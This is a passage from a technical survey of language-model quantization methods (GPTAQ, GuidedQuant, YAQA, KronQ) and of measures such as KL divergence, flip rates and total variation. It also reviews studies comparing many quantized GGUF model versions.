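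| For both (GPTAQ) | 7.36 | 69.6% |

Correcting inherited error alone lowered perplexity almost as much as GPTQ did. The accuracy figures make GPTAQ's advantage over GPTQ look too large, because the GPTQ row comes from a run that rounded the activations only after the weights. When Li and colleagues rounded the activations first, as they do for GPTAQ, GPTQ reached 68.6%, which cuts GPTAQ's lead from two and a half points to one.

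With weight-only quantization at 3 bits in groups of 128, GPTAQ lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 6.88 to 6.59, but that of Llama-2 13B only from 5.42 to 5.41. The correction can also raise perplexity. *KronQ* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA-3 70B, quantized to 4 bits with one scale per row, had a perplexity of 27 with GPTQ and 399 with GPTAQ. The model's first layers contain extreme weights that enlarge the shared scale. With groups of 128, both methods scored about 3.2, close to the unquantized model's 2.85.

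LoaQ, from Lin and Wan, matches the output of each linear layer to the original model's, then does the same for the output of the whole attention or MLP sub-block, and finally for that output after normalization.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the loss

Looking forward requires gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output shows how much a small change in each output value, at each token, would raise or lower the loss. Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedQuant*, multiply each output error by this gradient before squaring it. If $y_{it}$ is output $i$ at token $t$ and $g_{it}$ is its gradient, the objective is

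$$\sum_{i,t} g_{it}^2\,(y_{it}-\hat y_{it})^2.$$

Unlike a fixed weight for each output, these gradients change how GPTQ rounds, because they vary from token to token. Each row gets its own version of GPTQ's matrix,

$$H_i = \sum_t g_{it}^2\,x_t x_t^\top,$$

in which the tokens that matter most for that output count most. Storing one such matrix per row would take about 69 billion entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, so GuidedQuant averages them over a few groups of rows.

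Kim and colleagues added this objective to QTIP, a format that encodes long runs of weights together. For Llama-2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.12 in this test before quantization, the objective lowered perplexity from 6.82 to 6.11 at 2 bits and from 5.17 to 5.16 at 4 bits. GuidedQuant still does not account for how errors in different outputs combine.

### YAQA: approximating the effect on KL divergence

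YAQA, short for "Yet Another Quantization Algorithm", does account for such combinations. Tseng and colleagues start from the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence introduced in the first section, $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{vec}(E)^\top G\,\mathrm{vec}(E)$, where $E = W - \hat W$ contains one layer's rounding errors and $G$ is the Hessian. This approximation needs no gradient term, however well the model was trained. GuidedQuant uses the loss on real text, so it has to assume that training has converged.

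Each entry of $G$ measures the error caused by changing a pair of weights together. To estimate $G$, a program runs text through the original model and samples next tokens from the model's probabilities. It then computes the gradient $M$ of the loss on those tokens, a matrix of the same shape as $W$. The entry of $G$ for a pair of weights is the average product of the two corresponding entries of $M$.

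For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $G$ is far too large to store, so YAQA replaces it with two small matrices: $H_I$ describes how inputs interact, and $H_O$ describes how outputs interact. The cost of changing the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ together with the weight from input $l$ to output $k$ becomes the product $(H_O)_{ik}(H_I)_{jl}$. This structure is called a Kronecker product, written $G \approx H_O \otimes H_I$, and it turns the objective into

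$$\mathrm{tr}(E^\top H_O\,E\,H_I).$$

The two matrices have about 34 million entries in total. GPTQ's objective is the special case in which $H_O$ is the identity matrix and $H_I$ is the usual $H$.

Tseng and colleagues give two ways to compute the matrices. Version A treats the tokens in a text as independent and refines the two matrices in turn, up to three times. Version B uses the gradient of each whole sequence, so it includes interactions between tokens. It makes a single pass over the text and averages

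$$H_I = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}[M^\top M], \qquad H_O = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[MM^\top],$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of outputs and inputs.

### Rounding across rows as well as columns

LDLQ corrects each weight for rounding errors in the same row. YAQA also corrects it for errors in the same column and for errors elsewhere in the matrix:

$$\hat W = Q\big(W + E L_I + L_O^\top E + L_O^\top E L_I\big).$$

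The matrices $L_I$ and $L_O$ are the triangular factors from the LDL decompositions of $H_I$ and $H_O$, with the diagonals of $L_I$ and $L_O$ removed. They are strictly triangular, so each weight depends only on weights the program has already rounded. The program starts in one corner and works across the matrix one diagonal at a time. A layer with 4,096 rows and columns takes 8,191 steps, about twice as many as LDLQ needs.

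We can show the effect by transposing the two-weight example from the GPTQ section. Suppose a layer has one input, fixed at 1, and two outputs, each with a weight of 0.4. The grid is again the whole numbers. Later layers use mostly the sum of the outputs, so $H_O$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere.

| Method | Rounded weights | Layer output error | Error weighted by $H_O$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
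| LDLQ | (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| YAQA | (0, 1) | 0.52 | 0.088 |

LDLQ rounds each row separately, so both weights become 0. YAQA rounds the first weight to 0, raises the target for the second to 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, and rounds it to 1. Compared with LDLQ, YAQA increases the layer's output error by more than half but reduces the estimated harm to the model by a factor of seven.

KronQ uses the same kind of approximation but rounds a whole column at once, as GPTQ does. Lee and colleagues prove that the output-side matrix then cancels out of the adjustments to later columns, so in the example, KronQ's rounding step alone would also give (0, 0). KronQ therefore uses the output-side matrix before rounding, when it rescales and rotates the rows of weights so that important outputs lose less precision.

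KronQ also uses the same matrix to allocate bits. The attention query, key and value matrices share their inputs, so a score based on inputs alone cannot rank them, but one based on gradients can. Lee and colleagues started from a 2-bit Llama-2 7B with a perplexity of 8.19 and gave one type of weight matrix a third bit. Perplexity fell to 7.21 when they chose the type with the highest gradient-based score and to 7.40 when they chose by input strength, with an average of 2.17 bits in both cases.

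### What YAQA's error bound promises

Tseng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the second-order estimate of the damage from rounding one layer. In a slightly tighter form that follows from the same proof, it is

$$\mathrm{vec}(E)^\top G\,\mathrm{vec}(E) \;\le\; \|G\|_F\left(\|E\|_F^2\sqrt{2-2c} \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{tr}(D_I)\,\mathrm{tr}(D_O)}{\|H_I\|_F\,\|H_O\|_F}\,\sigma^2\right),$$

on average over the rounding errors. Here $\sigma^2$ limits the average squared error of a single rounding, and $D_I$ and $D_O$ are the diagonal matrices from the two decompositions. The cosine similarity $c$ measures how well $H_O \otimes H_I$ matches the true Hessian, with 1 for a perfect match up to scale. The first term therefore covers the error of the approximation, and the second covers the rounding itself.

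The limit is useful only if the match is very good. With any rounding method, the weight change satisfies $\mathrm{vec}(E)^\top G\,\mathrm{vec}(E) \le \|G\|_F\|E\|_F^2$. At $c = 0.5$, the first term of the limit alone is as large as this general bound, and shrinking it to a tenth requires $c = 0.995$. Tseng and colleagues report similarities only relative to the best one they measured, so we can tell that YAQA's matrices match $G$ much better than LDLQ's do, but not how small the limit is for a real model.

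The theorem also covers only one layer at a time, with all the others at full precision. It puts an upper bound on the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, not on the divergence itself, and it doesn't cover large errors caused by clipping. Tseng and colleagues call YAQA "provably better" than LDLQ because the rounding part of its bound is smaller when a few directions dominate $H_O$, which was the case in the layers they examined. A smaller upper bound makes a smaller error likely but doesn't guarantee one in every layer.

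Closeness to $G$ may not be the best way to choose the two matrices. Birnick and Saab (2026), in *WaterKron and FlipFlop Hessian*, instead derive a criterion from the error expected at high precision. They report consistently lower KL divergence and perplexity than with matrices chosen for the closest entry-by-entry match to $G$.

### YAQA against LDLQ and GuidedQuant

For the main comparison, Tseng and colleagues used the QTIP format with random rotations and no fine-tuning. They measured KL divergence on WikiText-2 and averaged accuracy over five question-answering tasks. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with version B of YAQA. The original model's accuracy is 67.67%.

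| Bits | KL, LDLQ | KL, YAQA | Accuracy, LDLQ | Accuracy, YAQA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 67.58% | 67.73% |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 67.58% | 67.24% |
| 2 | 0.497 | 0.335 | 65.45% | 66.19% |

YAQA cuts the KL divergence by about a third at every precision. Accuracy rises by 0.15 points at 4 bits, falls by 0.34 at 3 bits and rises by 0.74 at 2 bits. The number of questions implies a standard error of roughly 0.4 points for each average, so only the 2-bit difference is likely to be real. The three smaller Llama models in the study also gain 1.3 to 3.4 points of accuracy at 2 bits.

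One of the five tasks, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, could hardly have shown a difference. The 70B model and all its quantized versions score between 62.17% and 62.29% on it, about what a model would get by always answering yes.

GuidedQuant's KL divergence falls between those of LDLQ and YAQA. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 2 bits, the values are 0.356 for LDLQ, 0.317 for GuidedQuant and 0.241 for YAQA. At 4 bits, they are 0.019, 0.018 and 0.013.

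Having the right objective isn't enough if the search is poor. DiscQuant uses gradient descent on the KL divergence itself to decide whether to round each weight up or down. On the 8B model with ordinary 4-bit integers, it reached a KL divergence of 0.061, worse than LDLQ's 0.038 and YAQA's 0.029.

### Cost

Version A of YAQA takes about 20 GPU-hours with 20 million tokens of text for a model with 10 billion weights. Version B takes about 30 GPU-hours with 64,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens, but far fewer sequences give most of the benefit. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B quantized to 2 bits with version B.

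| Method | Sequences | GPU-hours | KL divergence | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LDLQ | 4,000 | 1.5 | 0.285 | 56.3% |
| YAQA | 2,000 | 1 | 0.227 | 62.1% |
| YAQA | 8,000 | 4 | 0.212 | 63.3% |
| YAQA | 64,000 | 30 | 0.205 | 66.1% |

One GPU-hour is enough for nearly three quarters of the reduction in KL divergence. At 2 bits, even the version that uses the most compute scores 18 points lower on GSM8K than the original model, which scores 84.3%. The quantized model runs as fast as one quantized with LDLQ in the same format.

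YAQA needs gradients through the whole model and roughly twice LDLQ's storage for the matrices, whereas QEP and GPTAQ need only forward passes. The rounding step is less of an obstacle, because *FastKron* (2026) presents an algorithm that handles the same kind of two-matrix objective with compute that grows at the same rate as GPTQ's.

### Combining both directions

YAQA treats every other layer as unquantized, so it does not correct inherited error. Lee and colleagues compared YAQA with KronQ, which can include GPTAQ's correction. Both methods used the same 2-bit integer grid, with one scale per row, and the same calibration text. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity.

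| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| YAQA, version B | 10.07 | 19.42 |
| KronQ without the correction | 10.18 | 14.32 |
| KronQ with the correction | 8.19 | 11.82 |

Most of KronQ's advantage on Llama-2 7B comes from correcting inherited error. Leaving out the output-side rotation has a much smaller effect, raising perplexity from 8.19 to 8.46. At 4 bits, the three methods differ by at most 0.04 on either model. The calibration text also came from WikiText-2, and the comparison doesn't include KL divergence, so it can't show which method stays closest to the original model.

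Tseng and colleagues tested another way to compensate for layers already rounded, recovery fine-tuning, which trains the weights that are still unrounded. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 2 bits, it lowered LDLQ's KL divergence from 0.356 to 0.185, below YAQA's 0.241 without fine-tuning. YAQA with fine-tuning reached 0.147. Compensating for earlier layers and accounting for later ones therefore correct partly different errors, at least at 2 bits.

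### Gemma 3 12B: preserving a model or its scores

Google released a 4-bit version of its open model Gemma 3 12B, made with quantization-aware training. Tseng and colleagues compared this version with the original model and with their own 4-bit versions, which they did not fine-tune. They estimate that Google's training used about 100 times as much data as YAQA.

Google's version scores slightly better than the original on the usual measures. Its average accuracy on five tasks is 70.83%, compared with 70.22% for the original, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 is 7.56, compared with 7.85. But its KL divergence from the original is 0.089, higher than either YAQA version's, even though it was trained with the original model's outputs as a target.

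The accuracy gain is small enough to be chance, but perplexity on C4 also fell. Training probably did more than correct the rounding errors. As in the earlier comparison of GPTQ with fine-tuning on the loss, a model can get better at predicting text while moving away from the original model.

Perplexity can't show how far a model's predictions have moved. The two Gemma models' perplexities, 7.85 and 7.56, differ by 0.038 on the logarithmic scale. The WikiText-2 perplexities of Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately, differ by the same amount (5.68 and 5.47). But the KL divergence between the two Llama models is 0.197, more than twice the value for the two Gemma models.

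Which version is better depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants good answers to questions like those in the tests has no reason to avoid Google's version. A developer who has already tested the original model and wants those results to carry over to the quantized one has a reason to prefer YAQA's. Equal scores on five tasks don't show how a model behaves outside those tasks, but a KL divergence of zero on every input would guarantee the same scores as the original on any test.

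## Unchanged accuracy, changed answers: counting flips

Suppose a model and its quantized copy answer the same 1,000 test questions. In the copy, 50 right answers become wrong and 50 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is exactly the same, yet 100 outcomes, or 10%, have flipped. If $n_-$ of $N$ answers go from right to wrong and $n_+$ go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{N}.$$

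The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the change in accuracy, and it can be much larger. A change from one wrong answer to another affects neither number.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed flips as a measure of how much compression damages a language model. They tested chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and Yi (6 and 34 billion). They used six quantization schemes: GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, SmoothQuant at 8 bits, and the 8- and 4-bit formats of the bitsandbytes library.

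On seven tasks with short answers, the quantized models' accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original's. But in the paper's main comparison, up to 13.6% of answers flipped, and only 8-bit GPTQ caused almost no flips. Harder tasks had more flips. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes format, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. The flip rate also rose with KL divergence. Their rank correlation on MMLU was 0.981, so ranking the quantized models by either measure gives nearly the same order.

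The results on longer answers were mixed. With the two bitsandbytes formats, 12% to 30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, which requires reasoning through several steps, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA's trivia questions. Dutta and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored out of ten. All six quantized versions of Llama 2 70B scored below the original's 7.43, at 6.80 to 7.23. But two quantized versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 above their original, so noise in the scores could explain much of the difference. The researchers also read the 70B model's responses and found that it made more errors and ignored instructions more often after quantization, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

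### Flips in llama.cpp formats

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks at six precisions, for a total of 120 configurations. One precision was the original, which leaves 100 comparisons against it.

On MMLU and PIQA, the 4-bit K-quant changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points but flipped 2.5% to 5.4% of answers. The 2-bit K-quant flipped 7% to 17%. Results on the two yes-or-no benchmarks, BoolQ and CausalBench, were much stranger.

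| Model and benchmark | Format | Accuracy, original → quantized | Flips |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Q4_0 | 32.1% → 32.1% | 2.9% |
| Teuken 7B, PIQA | Q4_0 | 68.9% → 68.7% | 4.8% |
| Teuken 7B, BoolQ | Q4_0 | 68.7% → 67.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | Q2_K | 44.3% → 62.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2B, CausalBench | Q4_0 | 50.1% → 48.9% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2B, BoolQ | Q2_K | 62.2% → 62.2% | 0% |

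On CausalBench, the original Gemma 2B answered "no" to every question and its Q4_0 version answered "yes" to nearly all of them. About half the correct answers are "yes", so accuracy hardly changed. The 2-bit Llama also apparently answered "yes" almost every time on BoolQ, where 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so it gained 18 points.

The last row shows that the flip rate can miss changes in a model's probabilities. Gemma 2B answered "yes" to every BoolQ question at every precision, so no answer flipped, although its next-token probabilities changed.

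The test setup probably made flips more common than in normal use. The models saw no example questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The same model scored 65% in Malinovskii and colleagues' tests.

### Margins

A program that picks the most probable option compares logits. Call the gap between the two highest logits the margin. If option $a$ leads option $b$, the margin is $z_a - z_b = \ln(p_a/p_b)$, and quantization reverses their order when

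$$\Delta z_b - \Delta z_a > z_a - z_b.$$

When the margin is small, the top token can change even if the KL divergence is tiny, as in the near tie in the first section. If the probabilities change from (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) to (0.40, 0.41, 0.19), the original margin is ln(0.41/0.40) ≈ 0.025, and the KL divergence is about 0.0002.

If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a margin $m$, the chance that the choice changes is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% at a tie, 16% when the margin equals one standard deviation and 2.3% when it equals two.

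*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this account on reward models, which score responses so that a training program can prefer the better one. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed preferences had an original margin below two standard deviations. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that, with 4-bit weights and activations, about half of the choices with a margin below 0.1 changed, as expected (47% in one model and 51% in another).

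Margins also help to explain why gains and losses nearly balance. Models are less sure of their wrong answers, so quantization changes those more often. This helps make up for the fact that a changed wrong answer is a gain only if it lands on the one right option, when any change to a right answer is a loss. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantizing the model to 4 bits with GPTQ changed 3.7% of its right answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones.

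Suppose the original model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, the quantized model loses 24 of the right answers and changes 33 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 33 become right, as would happen if the model chose at random among the other three options, accuracy falls by 1.3 points. Dutta and colleagues report that the share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If it is half, accuracy falls by about 0.7 points while about 4% of answers flip between right and wrong. The gains and losses therefore cancel only approximately, and they may not do so for another model or task.

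### From KL divergence to changed tokens

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) develops a first-order theory of how many choices change at a given KL divergence and tests it on 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included rounding, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise. The theory concerns changes in the top token, whether or not either token is right.

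Let $\rho$ be the density of margins near zero, so that a share of about $\rho m$ of positions has a margin below a small value $m$. If quantization shifts margins by a typical amount $|\Delta g|$, only positions with smaller margins can change, and about half the shifts go in the harmless direction. The share of changed tokens is therefore

$$\text{changed} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|.$$

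With $\rho = 0.1$ and a typical shift of 0.2, about 1% of top tokens change. When errors are small, doubling every logit error doubles this share and quadruples the KL divergence, so the share should grow with the square root of the KL divergence.

The measurements fit this square-root relationship well for one model on one collection of text. The relationship also explains why a large reduction in KL divergence can prevent few changes in the model's choices. Quantization-aware training of Gemma 3 cut the KL divergence to 0.29–0.57 times its value after ordinary quantization, but cut the share of changed tokens only to 0.55–0.77 times its value.

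Comparisons across texts are less reliable, because reports usually average KL divergence over tokens before anyone takes the square root. For example, two texts can both have an average KL divergence of 0.01. If every position in the first text has a divergence of 0.01, its average square root is 0.1. If one position in ten in the second text has 0.1 and the others have zero, its average square root is only 0.032. The first text should then have about three times as many changed tokens. GSM8K resembles the second text, since most of its tokens are nearly certain. Across models and texts, the number of changed tokens per unit of root KL varied fourfold.

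Total variation avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|,$$

and it grows in proportion to small errors at every position. The share of changed tokens divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the values lay between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that about 5% of top tokens change. When Almeida Felicio compared pairs from different models and texts whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked 10.8% of the pairs wrongly and total variation 1.3%.

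This rule works only if both numbers describe the same choice. In Qamar and colleagues' PIQA results, total variation with Q4_0 was 0.56 for Teuken 7B and 0.03 for Mistral 7B, but the flip rates were similar, at 4.8% and 4.1%. They measured total variation at the first token after the prompt, whereas the models' answers depended on the probabilities of whole answer texts.

### Where the theory fails

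The square-root rule holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25. Above that, the number of changed tokens grows faster than the rule predicts. At 2 bits, plain rounding changed 94% to 100% of top tokens, so the share could hardly rise further. The derivation also considers only the top two tokens, and a third token sometimes overtakes both.

Code was a harder test. Almeida Felicio registered predictions for eight of the models before generating the code. The ratio to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, but the prediction that different compression methods would share one KL curve failed for all eight. In a later test of three new models, the ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo.

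*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) is an outside test on a much smaller model, which picks one of several fixed options instead of writing text. On familiar kinds of tasks, the ratio of changed choices to total variation was 0.92 after weight rounding. Removing layers gave a ratio of 0.07, because it changed the probabilities a lot without reordering the options. On public benchmarks, where the model was mostly guessing and far more choices were near ties, the ratio for rounding rose to 1.83.

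Researchers also disagree about what rounding does to margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size, according to *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026). In *Sirius-Tiamat*, rounding instead lowered margins by a roughly constant amount and added noise. Under both patterns, near ties are the most likely to flip.

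### One changed token changes the rest

Almeida Felicio's counts compare the two models on the same preceding text. When each model generates its own text, the preceding text is the same only until the first token where they differ. After that, even two identical models could produce different continuations, because they would be continuing different text.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, the chance that a 100-token output stays identical is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 500 tokens it is less than 1%.

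Assuming that tokens change independently gives only a rough estimate, because near ties cluster. If half of all prompts lead to text with no near ties, and the other half lead to text where each token has a 2% chance of changing, the average is still 1%, but about 57% of 100-token outputs would stay identical. The average rate alone can't distinguish this case from one where every token has a 1% chance of changing.

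*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports evidence of such clustering. When each model always took its most probable token, 30% to 64% of GSM8K outputs differed between numerical precisions, with answers limited to 256 tokens. If changes were independent and 36% of outputs matched after 256 tokens, fewer than 2% would match after 1,024. But on 50 harder problems with longer answers, the share of differing outputs did not grow with length. The number of low-margin steps explained the differences better than length did, although 50 problems are a small sample.

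Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, proposed measuring where the two models' outputs first differ. The original model writes a continuation, always taking its top token. The quantized model then reads that continuation in a single pass, and the evaluator finds the first position where the quantized model's top token differs from the original's. A second measure, the share of divergent tokens, counts all such positions.

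Deiseroth and colleagues also proved that two models can have almost equal perplexity even when their top tokens differ at every position. In their proof, the top two tokens are almost equally likely at every position, so swapping them barely changes any probability.

The quantized model's perplexity on the original model's output is more informative. Whenever the quantized model ranks another token above the original's, it gives the original's token a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 to the total loss. The share of divergent tokens therefore can't exceed the natural logarithm of this perplexity divided by ln 2. At a perplexity of 1.07, at most about 10% of tokens can diverge.

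The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. Two of the versions use plain 8-bit rounding for 150 of the model's components and leave the rest at 16 bits.

| Version | WikiText-2 perplexity | Mean tokens before the first difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 5.472 | – |
| LLM.int8() | 5.505 | 36.1 |
| 150 components at 8 bits, chosen by perplexity | 5.500 | 46.3 |
| 150 components at 8 bits, chosen by first difference | 5.489 | 71.7 |
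| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.665 | 11.1 |

GPTQ raised perplexity by only 3.5%, but the quantized model's top token first differed from the original's after 11 tokens on average. If changes were independent, about 8% of tokens would change, similar to the 8% to 13% that Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen3-32B.

### Long reasoning

A different token doesn't always change the conclusion, since two solutions in different words can reach the same number. In long reasoning, though, some tokens determine what the model does next. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared an original model with its 3-bit AWQ version on the same reasoning text. The KL divergence between them was highest where the quantized model chose words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. The quantized model also produced more of these hesitation words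 relative to mathematical content.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes a more severe failure in Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits per weight. On 200 competition problems, 95% of the quantized model's answers reached the length limit, compared with 27% of the original's, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, up from 12%. The two models finished similar shares of their answers within the first few dozen tokens, so a test of short outputs could have missed the problem.

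This model had also been through quantization-aware training, which taught it to continue a teacher's reasoning but gave it no practice in continuing text that contained its own errors. The paper gives this lack of practice as the main cause of its failure. Ordinary post-training quantization may fail differently.

### Whether flips between uncertain answers matter

A flip may seem harmless if the original model was nearly undecided, and Blagojevich and Sunderland's results partly support this view. They tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose from fixed options, such as whether an agent should call a tool. In the 9-billion-weight model, 90% of the choices that Q4_K_M changed were on the 16.3% of questions where the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7.

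Some decisions also change without any quantization. Restarting the server, switching serving software or changing how the server grouped requests altered up to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Q8_0 changed about 1%, close to that maximum, while the 4-bit formats changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

The objection is strongest for average accuracy. If a model's first choice is right 41% of the time and its second choice 40%, swapping them lowers accuracy on those questions by one percentage point. This reasoning assumes that the errors don't consistently push answers in one direction, but the 2-bit Llama's answers on BoolQ shifted towards "yes".

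In the 27-billion-weight model, Q4_K_M changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. The number of correct answers fell by a net six, but 436 answers went from right to wrong. Such a change matters to a person affected by a single decision, even if average accuracy barely moves. Developers who reuse stored outputs also need the answers to stay the same, however close the original choice was.

The number of changes doesn't measure how serious they are. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K text and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" that behaviour has changed. A change matters little if it settles a near tie between two synonyms differently, but it could matter a great deal if the near tie was between refusing and answering a dangerous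 request.

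## Ranking 69 quantized models by KL divergence

Dutta and colleagues found that quantized models with a higher KL divergence also flip more answers. Many users go further and treat the download with the lowest KL divergence as the best. This shortcut is appealing because a popular model can have hundreds of GGUF versions, and running a full set of benchmarks on each takes a lot of compute.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on 69 public GGUF versions of two models. KL divergence identified the badly damaged versions but didn't reliably rank the ones that were close to the original.

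### The models and the tests

| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mixture of experts, with 3 of 35 billion weights active per token | All 24 billion weights active, specialised in code |
| Versions | 28, from 5 publishers | 41, from 3 publishers |
| Bits per weight | 2.17 to 6.14 | 1.88 to 9.84 |

The benchmarks covered coding (HumanEval and LiveCodeBench), instruction following (IFEval), tool calling (BFCL), mathematics (GSM8K, as text and as images) and general knowledge (MMLU). Devstral was also tested on MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark. Each version's overall score is the plain average of its benchmark scores. Qwen's average leaves out MMLU because even the original model often started reasoning when told to give only the answer, and the scoring software then failed to find its chosen answer.

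Nikolić and colleagues measured KL divergence from the 16-bit original with llama.cpp's tool, on WikiText passages of 512 tokens.

All four researchers belong to ByteShape, a company that published 18 of the 69 versions. One of its versions has the highest average score in the Qwen group, although 15 other versions have a lower KL divergence. ByteShape therefore benefits if users stop ranking versions by KL divergence.

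### The correlation near the original

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between KL divergence and average score. It would be −1 if a lower KL divergence always went with a higher score, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. The near-original versions are those with a KL divergence of at most 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral.

| Versions | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | −0.72 (28 versions) | −0.86 (41 versions) |
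| Near the original | 0.00 (17 versions) | −0.24 (16 versions) |
| The rest | −0.80 (11 versions) | −0.94 (25 versions) |

Neither of the correlations among near-original versions is statistically significant. The strong overall correlations come mainly from damaged versions, which have both high KL divergence and low scores.

The near-original versions also differ very little in score. Devstral's average scores run from 8.9% to 71.1% overall, but only from 69.0% to 71.1% among the 16 versions closest to the original. Two Q6_K files from different publishers have the same size and the same KL divergence, 0.0027, yet one scores 71.1% and the other 69.7%. That 1.4-point gap is two thirds of the range among the 16 versions. If it is mostly noise in the benchmarks, no quick measure could rank these versions well.

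The result held when Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the measurement, 13 of them on both models. These included the median and high percentiles of KL divergence, several forms of perplexity, agreement on the top token, passages of 8,192 tokens, and responses to a separate set of instructions. No variant gave a correlation stronger than 0.25, positive or negative, among the near-original quantized models.

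The instruction data matter because the choice of WikiText could favour some files. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026), from another publisher of the tested versions, warns that many calibration sets contain Wikipedia-like text in 512-token samples, which improves results on this test. The 14 results are not independent evidence, though, because the variants are closely related and all rely on the same benchmark scores, so noise in those scores would weaken every correlation.

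KL divergence was not much more useful for individual coding problems. On LiveCodeBench, five Qwen versions had a typical KL divergence only 8% to 22% higher on the problems they failed than on those they solved. Nikolić and colleagues also tried choosing the version with the lower KL divergence when only one of two versions had solved a problem. This picked the right version in 42% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance.

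This second test is less informative than it looks because every comparison included the same ByteShape version, whose average KL divergence was at least twice that of the other version. If its KL divergence was also higher on most individual problems, the rule would nearly always pick the other version, and the success rate would mostly reflect which version had solved more of the disputed problems.

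### The number and direction of disagreements

To explain the result, Nikolić and colleagues split a change in score into two parts. As in the section on flips, the change equals the gains minus the losses, divided by the number of prompts $N$. If $D$ results flip and a share $f$ of these disagreements are improvements, the gains are $fD$ and the losses $(1-f)D$. The difference is $(2f-1)D$, so

$$\text{quantized score} = \text{original score} + \frac{D\,(2f-1)}{N}.$$

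The score rises if $f$ is above one half and falls if it is below. For example, suppose the original solves 350 of 500 prompts, or 70%.

| Version | Disagreements | Improvements | $f$ | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 69.2% |
| B | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 71.2% |
| C | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 65.2% |

A measure that depends only on the number of disagreements would rank A first and give B and C the same rank, although B has the best score and C the worst.

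KL divergence behaves much like such a measure for versions close to the original. Among these versions, its correlation with the number of disagreements was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with $f$ was −0.14 and −0.41, neither significant. Across all versions, the correlation with $f$ was much stronger (−0.70 and −0.86), because disagreements in badly damaged versions are mostly losses.

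The formula is exact for tests that mark each prompt right or wrong and count all prompts equally. It is approximate for BFCL and MMLU, which average over categories.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest that direction depends on the task, because small deviations in a mathematical solution can compound, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding problem. The Qwen results partly fit this explanation. Among near-original versions, $f$ tended to fall as KL divergence rose on the image version of GSM8K when the model reasoned first (correlation −0.52), but not on the two coding tests (0.02 and 0.22). The Devstral results fit less well, since the correlation was close to zero on GSM8K and strongest on MMLU, at −0.67.

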